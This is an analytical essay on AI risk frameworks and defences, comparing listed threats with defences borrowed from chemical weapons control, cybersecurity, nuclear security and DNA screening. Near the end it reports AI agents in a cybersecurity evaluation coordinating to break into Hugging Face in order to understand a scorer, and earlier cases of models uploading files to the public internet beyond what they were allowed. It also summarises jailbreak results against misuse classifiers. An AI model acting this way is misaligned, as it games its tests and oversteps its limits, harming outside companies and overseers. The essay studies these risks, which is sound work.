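The developer would then have to test the shared step in every way specialists can think of, with safeguards off, ample computing power and expert help. Some testers already do part of this. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on an unreleased version of the model without biological safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. The developer would also have to show that attackers couldn't easily get the same help from another person, tool or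 model.

Any such conclusion would need an expiry date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably complete tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Reaching eight-hour tasks, which are 30 times as long, would take nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at that rate. Mythos Preview was solving tasks of that length less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out. AISI says it is unclear whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, but a developer relying on the old trend would have expected to have far more time.

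Even with all this evidence, the developer could claim only that, for the next few months, its model will add little to the danger from known kinds of plan. This claim is narrower than saying the category is safe, because people can cause biological or cyber disasters without AI.

OpenAI's recent system cards mostly avoid the broader claim. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups biology tests by whether they assess "High" or "Critical" ability, which are thresholds from the company's framework. It describes its cybersecurity tests as informing the assessment of Critical ability, which leaves room for judgement. The conclusions are about whole categories. As thezvi quotes them, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol "meet the Critical threshold" for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry.

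Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached the Critical rating even though no model broke into a fully protected target and the 15 hardest challenges in one outside evaluation went unsolved. In the same evaluation, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. This weighing of the results is sound, because a model that fails the hardest tasks can still succeed at others dangerous enough to justify the rating.

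The negative conclusions are harder to assess. The card says that GPT-6.2 Sol "does not reach the High threshold" for AI self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. That could mean that the tests gave good evidence that the model lacks this ability, or only that they failed to show that the model has it. The companies that said in 2025 that they could not rule out that their models could give novices dangerous help were clearer, because readers knew what the tests had not settled.

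SecureBio's overall finding about GPT-6.2 Astra is similarly limited. SecureBio reports mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities". This comparison doesn't show that any of the models is safe, particularly as OpenAI already rates GPT-6.2 Astra High.

OpenAI has also tried to test for dangers that nobody has listed. In one exploratory evaluation that Turner quotes, a model has to invent new methods for prediction problems in biology, and OpenAI scores the methods for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI argues that scientific creativity could open "threat-relevant avenues of research that are hard to anticipate", and calls the test a useful proxy for that ability. A low score would be only weak evidence about unlisted routes to harm, because OpenAI has no examples of newly invented ways to cause harm to check the proxy against.

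## What defences act on

A capability test can only include attacks that somebody has thought of, but a defence may also stop attacks that nobody has listed, depending on what it recognises or blocks. A virus scanner that looks for one known file stops only the attacks that use that file, while a lock stops any thief who needs to open it and can't, whatever the rest of the plan.

Defences act on five main kinds of thing.

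| What the defence acts on | Example | Unlisted plans it still stops | Cost to lawful users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known item | blocking a known malicious file | new plans that reuse the item | very low | attackers change the item |
| A method | detecting a way of stealing passwords, whatever the software | plans that use the method with new tools | some false alarms | attackers learn another method |
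| A step | barriers and guards around a reactor | any plan that has to pass that point | checks on everyone who passes | attackers go round, or guards miss them |
| Any misuse of a thing | a ban on using any chemical as a weapon | plans that use an unlisted chemical | low, if the lawful purpose is clear | intentions are hard to prove |
| The consequences | evacuation plans and hospital capacity | attacks and accidents of every kind | mostly money | the harm is too large, too fast or permanent |

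Defences often combine several of these. The treaty against chemical weapons, for example, uses both a list of items and a ban on misuse.

### Named chemicals and prohibited purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, has three lists of toxic chemicals and their ingredients, called schedules. Governments and inspectors use them to determine what to declare and check. The *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the treaty, states that these schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

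The definition is much broader. Under OPCW's text of Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the treaty allows and holds only types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

It also protects lawful users. Water companies need chlorine, which is not on any schedule, and a list that banned it would do far more harm than good. But the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* gives chlorine as an example of a choking agent, and anyone who uses it to kill people breaks the treaty. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force did so in Douma in 2018.

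Some entries in a schedule cover many chemicals at once, because they name a chemical family and include every combination of certain chemical groups. These entries still don't cover chemicals from other families.

*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how one such family came to be listed. Published sources had alleged for years that Soviet scientists had investigated novichoks, which were reportedly more toxic than the listed nerve agents, but the schedules did not change until June 2020. Governments considered listing novichoks only after somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. A second incident with the same chemical killed someone that summer.

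The poisonings broke the treaty from the start, because its general purpose criterion doesn't depend on the schedules. The gap in the schedules affected routine checking. Governments could have closed it earlier, because the treaty's guidelines had always allowed them to add a chemical for its toxicity or its similarity to a listed one, without waiting for an attack.

A ban based on purpose has different problems. In February 2026, five European governments accused Russia of using epibatidine, a toxin found in some South American frogs, to kill the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier. According to DW, they had found traces of the toxin in samples from his body and thought poisoning was "highly likely the cause of his death".

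The schedules name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) explains that the general purpose criterion still covers epibatidine, but that many toxins escape routine declaration and inspection because the schedules omit them. Russia rejects the accusation that it poisoned Navalny. Its representative also argued that toxins belong under the treaty on biological and toxin weapons, so the OPCW should not discuss them, according to The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту*.

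The Lieber Institute's analysis is more convincing on this point, since a toxin is a chemical and both treaties can apply to it. The dispute matters because the biological weapons treaty has no verification mechanism. A government can argue about purpose or scope, but not about whether a substance is on a list. Even an undisputed ban works mostly by deterring people and punishing them afterwards, unless somebody discovers the intention first.

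### Known-bad and known-good software

Computer security has a similar choice between listing what to block and listing what to allow. In his 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, the firewall inventor Marcus Ranum calls listing what to block "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus program of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. He cites industry estimates of 200 to 700 new threats a month, and argues that it would be easier to list the 30 good programs and let nothing else run.

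A list of good programs blocks a new virus on the day somebody writes it, without having to recognise the virus. Most malicious software has to get a computer to run it, and the list blocks that step.

Ranum also used this approach for detection. In 1994 he wrote software that read a firewall's activity log, discarded every entry he knew to be harmless, and showed the administrator the rest. It found errors he would never have thought to look for. This is a good use for a residual category because somebody looked at each case in it, so Ranum didn't need to estimate the probability of "other".

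Managers objected that their company networks were too complicated for anyone to know every program on them. Ranum replied that a technology chief who has no idea what the technology is doing shouldn't have the job. That is a bit unfair, because knowing roughly what a network does is much easier than keeping a complete list of its programs. If the list misses one program that the payroll department needs, people may not get paid. Mistakes in a list of what to allow therefore disrupt ordinary users, rather than helping attackers as mistakes in a list of what to block do.

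Attackers can also misuse something on the approved list. NotPetya reached its victims through tax software that any sensible list of approved programs would have included. Such a list might have limited what the attackers could do next, but it wouldn't have stopped them from getting in through the supplier.

Listing what to allow works best when lawful uses are few and change slowly. A bank could restrict an AI system to answering questions about accounts, and a company could give an AI agent access to only the ten websites it needs. But a general-purpose assistant has at least as many lawful uses as unlawful ones. Nobody could list every question that people may reasonably ask it, so its developer has to describe what to block instead.

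### The pyramid of pain

If defenders do list bad things, they can choose things that are hard for attackers to change. David Bianco, a security specialist, ranked the signs of an attack by how much trouble an attacker has when defenders block them. Bianco called the ranking the "pyramid of pain" and, a week later, combined it with the stages of an attack in *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013). From the bottom to the top, the levels are:

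- **Hash values:** a hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and the smallest change to the file produces a completely different one.
- **IP addresses:** the numerical addresses of computers on a network, which attackers can replace with little effort.
- **Domain names:** website names, which somebody has to register.
- **Network and host artefacts:** distinctive traces that an attacker's software leaves behind.
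- **Tools:** the software itself.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** how the attacker behaves, whatever the software.

Blocking a file's hash stops only one version of that file, while detecting an attacker's behaviour stops every tool that produces that behaviour, including tools that don't exist yet. Bianco thinks an attacker who keeps meeting behavioural detection must either give up or start again from scratch.

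The levels differ in size. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) reports that in January 2023 a shared database held about 5.5 million file hashes, 27,000 families of malicious software and 631 groups of attackers with characteristic methods. That is roughly 200 hashes for each family. Domain names don't fit the pattern. There were nearly 65 million of them, which Paine and colleagues suggest is partly because some malicious software generates new names automatically.

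One such program, Flubot, generated 25,000 possible domain names a month, but a defender who works out the formula can calculate the same names. In 2021 a filtering service for British public bodies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to reach Flubot's names. Across all threats it blocked about 160 million requests out of 602 billion, or fewer than 3 in 10,000.

Defences near the top of the pyramid burden lawful users more. A hash identifies one file, so it almost never causes a false alarm. Behaviour is harder to judge. For example, an intruder and the company's support staff might use the same remote-control program. Paine and colleagues suggest combining several vague signs. Suppose that two signs are independent, and each appears in 1% of innocent activity and 90% of attacks. An alarm that requires both would respond to only 0.01% of innocent activity, but would catch 81% of attacks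 instead of 90%.

Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, build on Bianco's idea with a method for making detection both robust and accurate. Paine and colleagues say that the exact trade-off between an attacker's pain and a defender's precision still needs research. They also defend the simple indicators at the bottom of the pyramid, because an attacker might not bother to change a file, and blocking it would then be an easy defence.

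How hard it is to adapt to a defence at each level also depends on the attacker. Bianco's ranking assumes that people need time to find or write a new tool, and longer to learn a new way of working. An AI system that could rewrite its tools in minutes would adapt much more easily to defences at the tool level, and perhaps at the behaviour level too. Defenders who face such systems may have to focus more on steps that an attacker can't avoid by being clever.

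### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators can't predict an attacker's plan, so they describe the attacker. A design basis threat is the adversary that a nuclear site's protection must be able to defeat. The public version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule includes a well-trained group that may split into several teams, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The commission keeps the exact numbers secret. The rule doesn't specify the day or route of the attack.

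The defences then act on a step. Attackers on the ground have to reach certain equipment to cause a release of radiation, so the guards have to stop them before they get there. In a standard engineering model, the chance of stopping an attack is

P(stop) = P(guards arrive in time) × P(guards win once they arrive).

If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the site stops 72% of attacks. Guards arrive in time if the barriers left after the first alarm delay the attackers longer than the guards take to respond. The attackers' numbers and weapons mostly affect the second probability. A designer can therefore estimate both probabilities from the attackers' means, without a list of plans. Testing the site against a variety of routes is still the best way to find a weak one.

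This approach fails if the real attacker has means that the description leaves out. In February 1993 terrorists exploded a truck bomb under the World Trade Center, and a man drove his car through a gate at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The commission added vehicle bombs to its description of the threat the following year. It revised the rule again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the 2007 version left out airliners, partly because the commission considered defending against them a job for other parts of the government.

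The description can also reflect what sites can afford. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the commission's staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The office thought this made the changes appear to depend on what the industry considered reasonable to defend against rather than on an assessment of the threat.

A good description is no help if the defences don't work when they are needed. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. They were far weaker than any adversary the site's designers had in mind. But a camera had been broken for months, and guards were so used to false alarms that they responded badly to the real ones.

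RAND's five levels of cyber attacker could serve the same purpose for AI developers. A company can promise that its computers will resist criminal gangs but not the most capable states. Outsiders learn more from that promise than from a list of attacks the company has blocked.

### All-hazards planning

Emergency managers often plan for consequences that many disasters share. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency recommends a basic plan for functions such as warning, evacuating and sheltering people, with supplements for particular hazards. A flood, a wildfire and a chemical leak can all force a town to evacuate, so one good evacuation plan is more useful to the town than three separate ones.

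Some evidence suggests that needs overlap this much. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office examined the 15 scenarios the government was using to plan for disasters, 12 of which were terrorist attacks. Of the 36 capabilities that emergency workers would need, it found that 30 applied to both terrorism and other disasters. Because planners had translated the scenarios into capabilities, the list's bias towards terrorism did less damage than it might have.

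Planning for consequences also helps with the "other" scenarios in Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk, because it lowers the damage *x* without anyone having to know the scenario *s* or its probability *p*. Apart from its cost, it burdens lawful users very little, but governments can be tempted to cut the funding when nothing has happened for a while.

Even general plans can depend too much on one imagined cause. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its planning had concentrated on influenza. It recommended that planners consider a wider range of scenarios. A country rated as well prepared may also fare badly. An international index of health security ranked the United States first in 2019, shortly before the start of the Covid pandemic, which killed more than a million Americans.

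Defences that act on consequences are weakest for the worst outcomes. Hospitals can treat the victims of a small attack whatever its cause, but a large enough attack would overwhelm them or kill their staff. A permanent dystopia would leave nobody outside it to organise a recovery. All-hazards planning is therefore a good second line of defence against catastrophes that people can recover from, but a poor substitute for prevention when they can't.

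### Misuse classifiers

AI developers mostly try to stop misuse earlier. One common defence is a misuse classifier, a program that reads what people ask an AI system, what the system answers, or both, and blocks anything that falls into certain categories of harm. A classifier for biological weapons can stop a request even if nobody wrote down the attacker's plan or the exact words in advance.

Developers' terms of use usually forbid customers to cause serious harm by any means, much like the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Classifiers screen for a list of particular kinds of content, much like the convention's schedules. A dangerous request outside the list would break the terms but pass the classifier. So would a harmless-looking request whose purpose is clear only from information the classifier doesn't have.

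The best-documented classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden and permitted content, used AI models to generate examples of both, and trained classifiers on the examples. Of 10,000 test prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by about 24%.

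Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that defeats the safeguards across many questions. A newer system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

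Even with refusal rates this low, most blocked conversations could be innocent, because very few users want to build a weapon. Suppose that 10 conversations in a million are genuine attempts and the classifier blocks 9 of them. With a false refusal rate of 0.38%, it would also block about 3,800 innocent conversations, and with a rate of 0.05% about 500. Even at the lower rate, fewer than one blocked conversation in 50 would be a genuine attempt. These errors are acceptable if a refusal delays a student by a few minutes, but a block would be a poor basis for reporting someone to the police.

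Restrictions do more harm to legitimate users where attackers and defenders ask for the same things. Security staff and intruders both look for weaknesses in a company's software, the staff to fix them and the intruders to exploit them. A classifier may not be able to tell from the text who is asking. Developers can check who the user is and give more access to people with a good reason, which is similar to asking whether someone's chlorine is for a swimming pool.

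### DNA synthesis screening

Many companies that make pieces of DNA for laboratories compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. These checks guard a step that some, but not all, biological attack plans would include.

Screening against a list of sequences is relatively precise but, like the schedules, it catches only what resembles a listed entry. Screening by function means checking whether a sequence would do something dangerous, whatever organism it comes from. This could catch sequences nobody has listed, but it requires predicting function reliably, and biologists still don't know what many sequences do. Poor predictions would let dangerous orders through or delay ordinary research.

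A 2024 US government framework for DNA synthesis screening planned to move from screening by organism towards screening by what a sequence does. It began with sequences from organisms and toxins that the government already regulated. From October 2026 it was due to add sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even from unregulated organisms. The framework applied to federally funded purchases and covered makers of DNA synthesis machines as well as companies that sell DNA. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They missed the deadline, which left the planned change in doubt.

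*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) tested whether four screening programs recognised versions of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Some programs did badly at first, but after an update the programs flagged on average 97% of the versions most likely to keep working. Wittmann and colleagues predicted by computer which versions would work and didn't make the proteins, so 97% is not a measured rate for real threats. The result does suggest that a list can cover close relatives of its entries if someone keeps improving the software that compares sequences with the list.

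### Whether a shared step replaces the list

If every plan has to pass one guarded step, it seems that nobody needs to list the plans. This would answer the argument that endless plans make defence futile. It works only if three things are true:

- Every plan passes the step.
- Defenders can watch the step and recognise misuse there.
- The attacker can't make a way round.

Nuclear weapons come closest to meeting these conditions. For reasons of physics, every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and this will hold for future designs too. Both materials are hard to produce, and governments can guard and count them. Chemical weapons have no comparable material, so the Chemical Weapons Convention needs a ban on misuse as well as its schedules of specific chemicals.

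Even in the nuclear case, inspectors have to know where to look. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked sites that governments had declared. After the war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme. Iraq still needed enriched uranium to build a bomb, but it had hidden this shared step from inspectors. In 1997 the agency adopted a new agreement that gives its inspectors wider access.

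In cybersecurity, the step that attacks share is easy to find but hard to use for defence. Bianco points out that almost every attack needs a network connection, apart from cases such as someone walking out with the data on a memory stick. But every lawful user needs a connection too, so blocking all connections would also stop the company's work. Recognising the malicious ones requires information about items or methods, and a good list makes this defence possible by supplying that information.

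Attackers can also undo much of a defence's benefit by going round it. Suppose 95% of attempts involve a guarded step and the guard stops 90% of those, so the defence stops about 86% of all attempts. If half of the attackers who would have used the step switch to an equally effective way round, the defence stops only about 43%, even though the guard still stops 90% of the attempts that reach it. For AI, the way round may be another system. A developer's classifiers can block every dangerous request to its own model and have little effect on the total risk if attackers can get equally good help from a model without safeguards.

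Defenders therefore still need a list, but it can be much shorter than a list of plans. For each step that plans share, they need to list the known ways round it, the assumptions under which it is unavoidable and the signs that somebody is avoiding it. The museum needs to know that builders have put up scaffolding and that a painting will travel by lorry next month, but it doesn't need to work out every theft that either would allow.

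## What company frameworks and laws list, and how the lists fared in 2026

AI developers list the dangers of their systems in frontier safety frameworks, and two recent laws refer to those frameworks. How much a developer has promised depends on how specifically its list describes the dangers. In July 2026 a developer's own AI agents attacked another company, which showed what the lists had covered and missed.

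### What the companies list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three harm categories, called Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, and OpenAI was still using these thresholds in its system card for GPT-6.2 in late 2026.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The requirement that it be measurable excludes any danger that nobody knows how to test for, however severe. It would probably exclude Chin's gradual loss of control, since no test of a single model could detect it.

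OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework, from 2023, and dropped it in the second. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion to OpenAI's rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. Dropping persuasion fits the five criteria, because its effects on a large population are slow and hard to measure. But persuasion is also a step in many other plans, so a model that became much better at it would make those plans more dangerous without crossing any threshold in the framework.

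OpenAI also studies several research categories for which it has set no thresholds. They include long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that cyber was the only category in which a threshold triggered safeguards against misalignment (the model acting in ways its developer did not intend). It also points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model at the Critical threshold. Both points became important in 2026.

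Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed more. Version 2.2, from May 2025, set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for AI research and development, and put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities to investigate. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that Anthropic published its reasons at length. Version 3 also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains how its models' capabilities, the threats it considers and its safeguards fit together. Unlike a table of thresholds, these reports can describe threat scenarios.

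Anthropic also still uses thresholds. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that neither model had crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. But it also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a model below the threshold could still be dangerous.

Google DeepMind has the broadest list of the twelve companies in the review. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research. It also has exploratory levels for "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to work out that something like avoiding oversight would serve its goals. Google DeepMind sets no limit on acceptable risk for these levels.

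Version 3.0 is less specific than the version before it. For CBRN weapons, version 2.0 referred to particular kinds of scientific protocol, while version 3.0 refers to uplift "in reference scenarios". For AI research, version 3.0 replaces a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, which an outsider could at least have tried to check, with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

### Meta's chain from outcome to capability

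Meta's framework, published in February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to model capabilities. For each outcome, it describes one or more threat scenarios and gives examples of the capabilities that would make a scenario possible. One outcome is the automated takeover of a company network that follows good security practice. In the scenario, AI carries out the whole attack to demand a ransom or steal trade secrets, for much less than criminals would charge. The enabling capability is reliably solving complex hacking challenges at a professional level.

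Meta's "outcome" leaves open how much harm results, so it isn't an outcome in the sense used earlier. Taking over one company's network would be a crime but rarely a catastrophe. The entry is still more useful than the word "cyber", because a reader can ask whether solving hacking challenges is good evidence that a model could carry out the scenario. The results of AISI's simulated attacks suggest that it often isn't.

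Only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. xAI is the only company in the review to publish something like an attack chain, which divides the making of a biological or chemical weapon with AI into five broad steps. Such detail doesn't help much if the company hasn't said what it will do about the threat, and xAI's overall score for risk treatment was 5%, the lowest of the twelve companies. It had also removed specific capability thresholds that appeared in an earlier draft.

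A framework can also stop covering a danger without anyone removing it from the list. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks in the review all let the company take account of what competitors' models already make possible. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that risk across the industry can then rise without anyone noticing. Suppose a company may release a model if it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe from the models already available. Ten releases could each stay within this limit and together add one percentage point.

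### What two laws list

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Every signatory to its safety chapter must consider four named risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk they identify, named or not, they must write scenarios, evaluate the model and estimate the level of risk.

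The Code therefore starts with harm categories but also requires developers to work at the level of threat scenarios. Its categories include manipulation, which OpenAI doesn't track in its own framework. As a signatory, OpenAI has to consider manipulation for the EU whether or not it meets the company's five criteria. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and Californian law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

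California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, combines a threshold for harm with a list of conduct. A "catastrophic risk" under the act is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

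- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers only a "single incident", which excludes harms that add up over many incidents, such as Bales's polycrisis. It also covers only what is "foreseeable", so the act has no residual category for harms nobody could have foreseen.

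The condition about human oversight leaves a less obvious gap. Suppose a state's hackers use an AI system to build malware like NotPetya, directing the system closely at every step. The damage could again be $10 billion, ten times the threshold, but the AI system would have had human oversight and no CBRN weapon would be involved. Unless the model also evaded somebody's control, the attack would apparently fall outside the definition, even though the same attack by an AI system acting alone would be covered.

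The companies set different thresholds for severe harm. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI's is much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The damage from NotPetya exceeded the dollar thresholds in SB 53 and xAI's framework but fell far short of OpenAI's, so two companies could both promise to prevent severe cyber harm and disagree about whether NotPetya was an example.

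### Whether "other risks" ever leads to a test

Most of these lists allow for dangers they don't name, but that helps only if somebody looks for those dangers and tests for the ones they find.

| List | Level of the named entries | What happens with other dangers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | harm category, with capability thresholds | OpenAI studies its research categories, with no thresholds |
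| Anthropic, version 2.2 | harm category, with capability thresholds | Anthropic investigates cyber operations and argues that it has mapped the main threats |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | harm category, with capability thresholds | no stated process for finding new categories |
| Meta | outcome, threat scenario and capability | Meta designs a new test if experts add an outcome or scenario |
| EU Code | harm category, then scenarios | the developer writes scenarios and runs tests if it identifies another risk |
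| SB 53 | outcome and kinds of conduct | nothing, because the act has no such clause |

Among the companies, Meta comes closest to having a clause on new risks that leads to a test. It holds periodic workshops with outside experts, allows for "entirely new risk domains", and commits to designing assessments for new scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Meta 75% for including new risks in its risk models, but criticized the high bar for starting the process. The model must be able to enable a threat scenario from beginning to end, so one that could carry out most of a new kind of attack would not qualify.

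Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on commitments to identify unknown risks before release, and none scored above 10%. Amazon and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, suggest that red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses) might reveal new risks. NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks" but doesn't promise to.

The first version of OpenAI's framework included a dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk, and acknowledged that the tracked ones were "almost certainly not exhaustive". Version 2 has no such workstream. OpenAI may still do some of this work, since its exploratory test of scientific creativity in biology was partly meant to detect routes to harm that are hard to anticipate. But without a commitment in the framework, it could stop without telling anyone.

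Anthropic's clause in version 2.2 required an argument instead of a search. For models that needed comprehensive testing, Anthropic committed to argue convincingly that it had mapped the most likely and most serious threats. This is like Kaplan's claim that a scenario list covers all the important cases. The people who mapped the threats would also judge whether the map was complete.

The EU's clause is stronger as written than any of these, because developers must put a newly identified risk through the same scenarios and evaluations as the four named ones. But the developer decides whether it has identified a new risk. A company that looks briefly and finds nothing has no further duty, and regulators would have to show that the search was inadequate.

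The scores measure published promises, so a company that does a great deal but writes little of it down would score badly. The reviewers work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework and has developed the kind of quantitative risk model that companies lose points for lacking. They based their 65 criteria on industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and they describe the standard as aspirational. The finding about unknown risks depends less on these choices than the overall scores do, because nearly all the companies had written almost nothing about them.

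### How much detail companies give, and why

Ziosi and colleagues similarly write that most organizations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Some frameworks connect their capability thresholds to harm scenarios, but the scenarios are general and often neglect outside factors, such as who the attackers are and what else they can obtain. This makes safeguards hard to justify, because nobody can show which harm they would prevent or how much they would reduce it.

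Developers can also use taxonomies of AI risk to find gaps in their lists, but taxonomies take a long time to build and can look more complete than they are when there is little evidence behind them.

One reason to keep scenarios secret is that they might help attackers. Microsoft promises to publish information about its models "with care taken to minimize information hazards", meaning knowledge that people could use to cause harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related problem with outside assessments. An assessor may need deep access to judge a model's safety, but that access could lead to misuse, theft or the disclosure of sensitive material. Assessors may also want to keep their own tests private.

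These reasons are strong for an attack plan but weak for a threat scenario. A criminal would probably learn little from Meta's statement that AI might automate an attack on a well-protected company. A developer could publish its scenarios and keep the tests and detailed chains private, much as nuclear regulators publish a general description of the attacker and keep the numbers secret. Auditors or regulators could read the private material in confidence.

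Legal risk may explain some of the vagueness better than secrecy does. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. A promise to "consider" a danger is almost impossible to break, so a company takes on more legal risk by promising a particular test for a particular scenario. The act may therefore discourage the detail that would make frameworks most useful, although companies also gain credibility from promises that outsiders can check.

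### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

An independent investigation that METR published in August found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* places the attack during training, but the accounts agree that it began inside OpenAI's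 own research, not with a customer.

OpenAI had listed cyber since the first version of its framework. It had also connected the category to misalignment, so it had considered, in general terms, that the attacker might be the model. It seems to have been less prepared for hundreds of agents cooperating. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most current assessments examine one model at a time, and few of the documents behind the MIT repository covered risks from many AI systems interacting.

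The motive was also unusual. Misuse scenarios usually involve a person who wants to cause harm, and loss-of-control scenarios usually involve an AI system that wants power or freedom. These agents apparently attacked a real company because it seemed useful for understanding a test. A planner who proposed an attack with this motive in 2025 might have had trouble getting colleagues to take it seriously.

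A developer runs a dangerous-capability test to find out whether a model could cause harm before anybody is exposed to it. In July the harm began during such a test. That matters most for the frameworks, because a rule that adds safeguards after a model reaches a threshold can come too late if the model can reach the outside world while the developer is still testing it.

### Earlier signs

Some of these elements had appeared at OpenAI before July. In September 2026, OpenAI announced rules for disclosing misalignment and described six earlier cases. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes two of them. In October 2025, OpenAI was testing a model's ability to cite public data. The model could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that. In April 2026, a group of agents that was supposed to use only local files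 had trouble sharing them, and one of them put the files on the public internet for the others.

In the first case a model went outside its test to get a better result, and in the second a group of agents used the internet to work together. The Hugging Face attack combined both on a much larger scale and added a break-in. Someone who had considered the two cases together might have described a scenario close to what happened.

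This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI chose the six cases from many observations, and it warns that they are not evidence of how often models misbehave. Uploading a file is also much less serious than attacking a company. Even so, companies should be able to use small incidents to improve their scenario lists. No company in the SaferAI review had committed to adding red-teamers' findings to its risk models, and all scored 10% or lower on this point.

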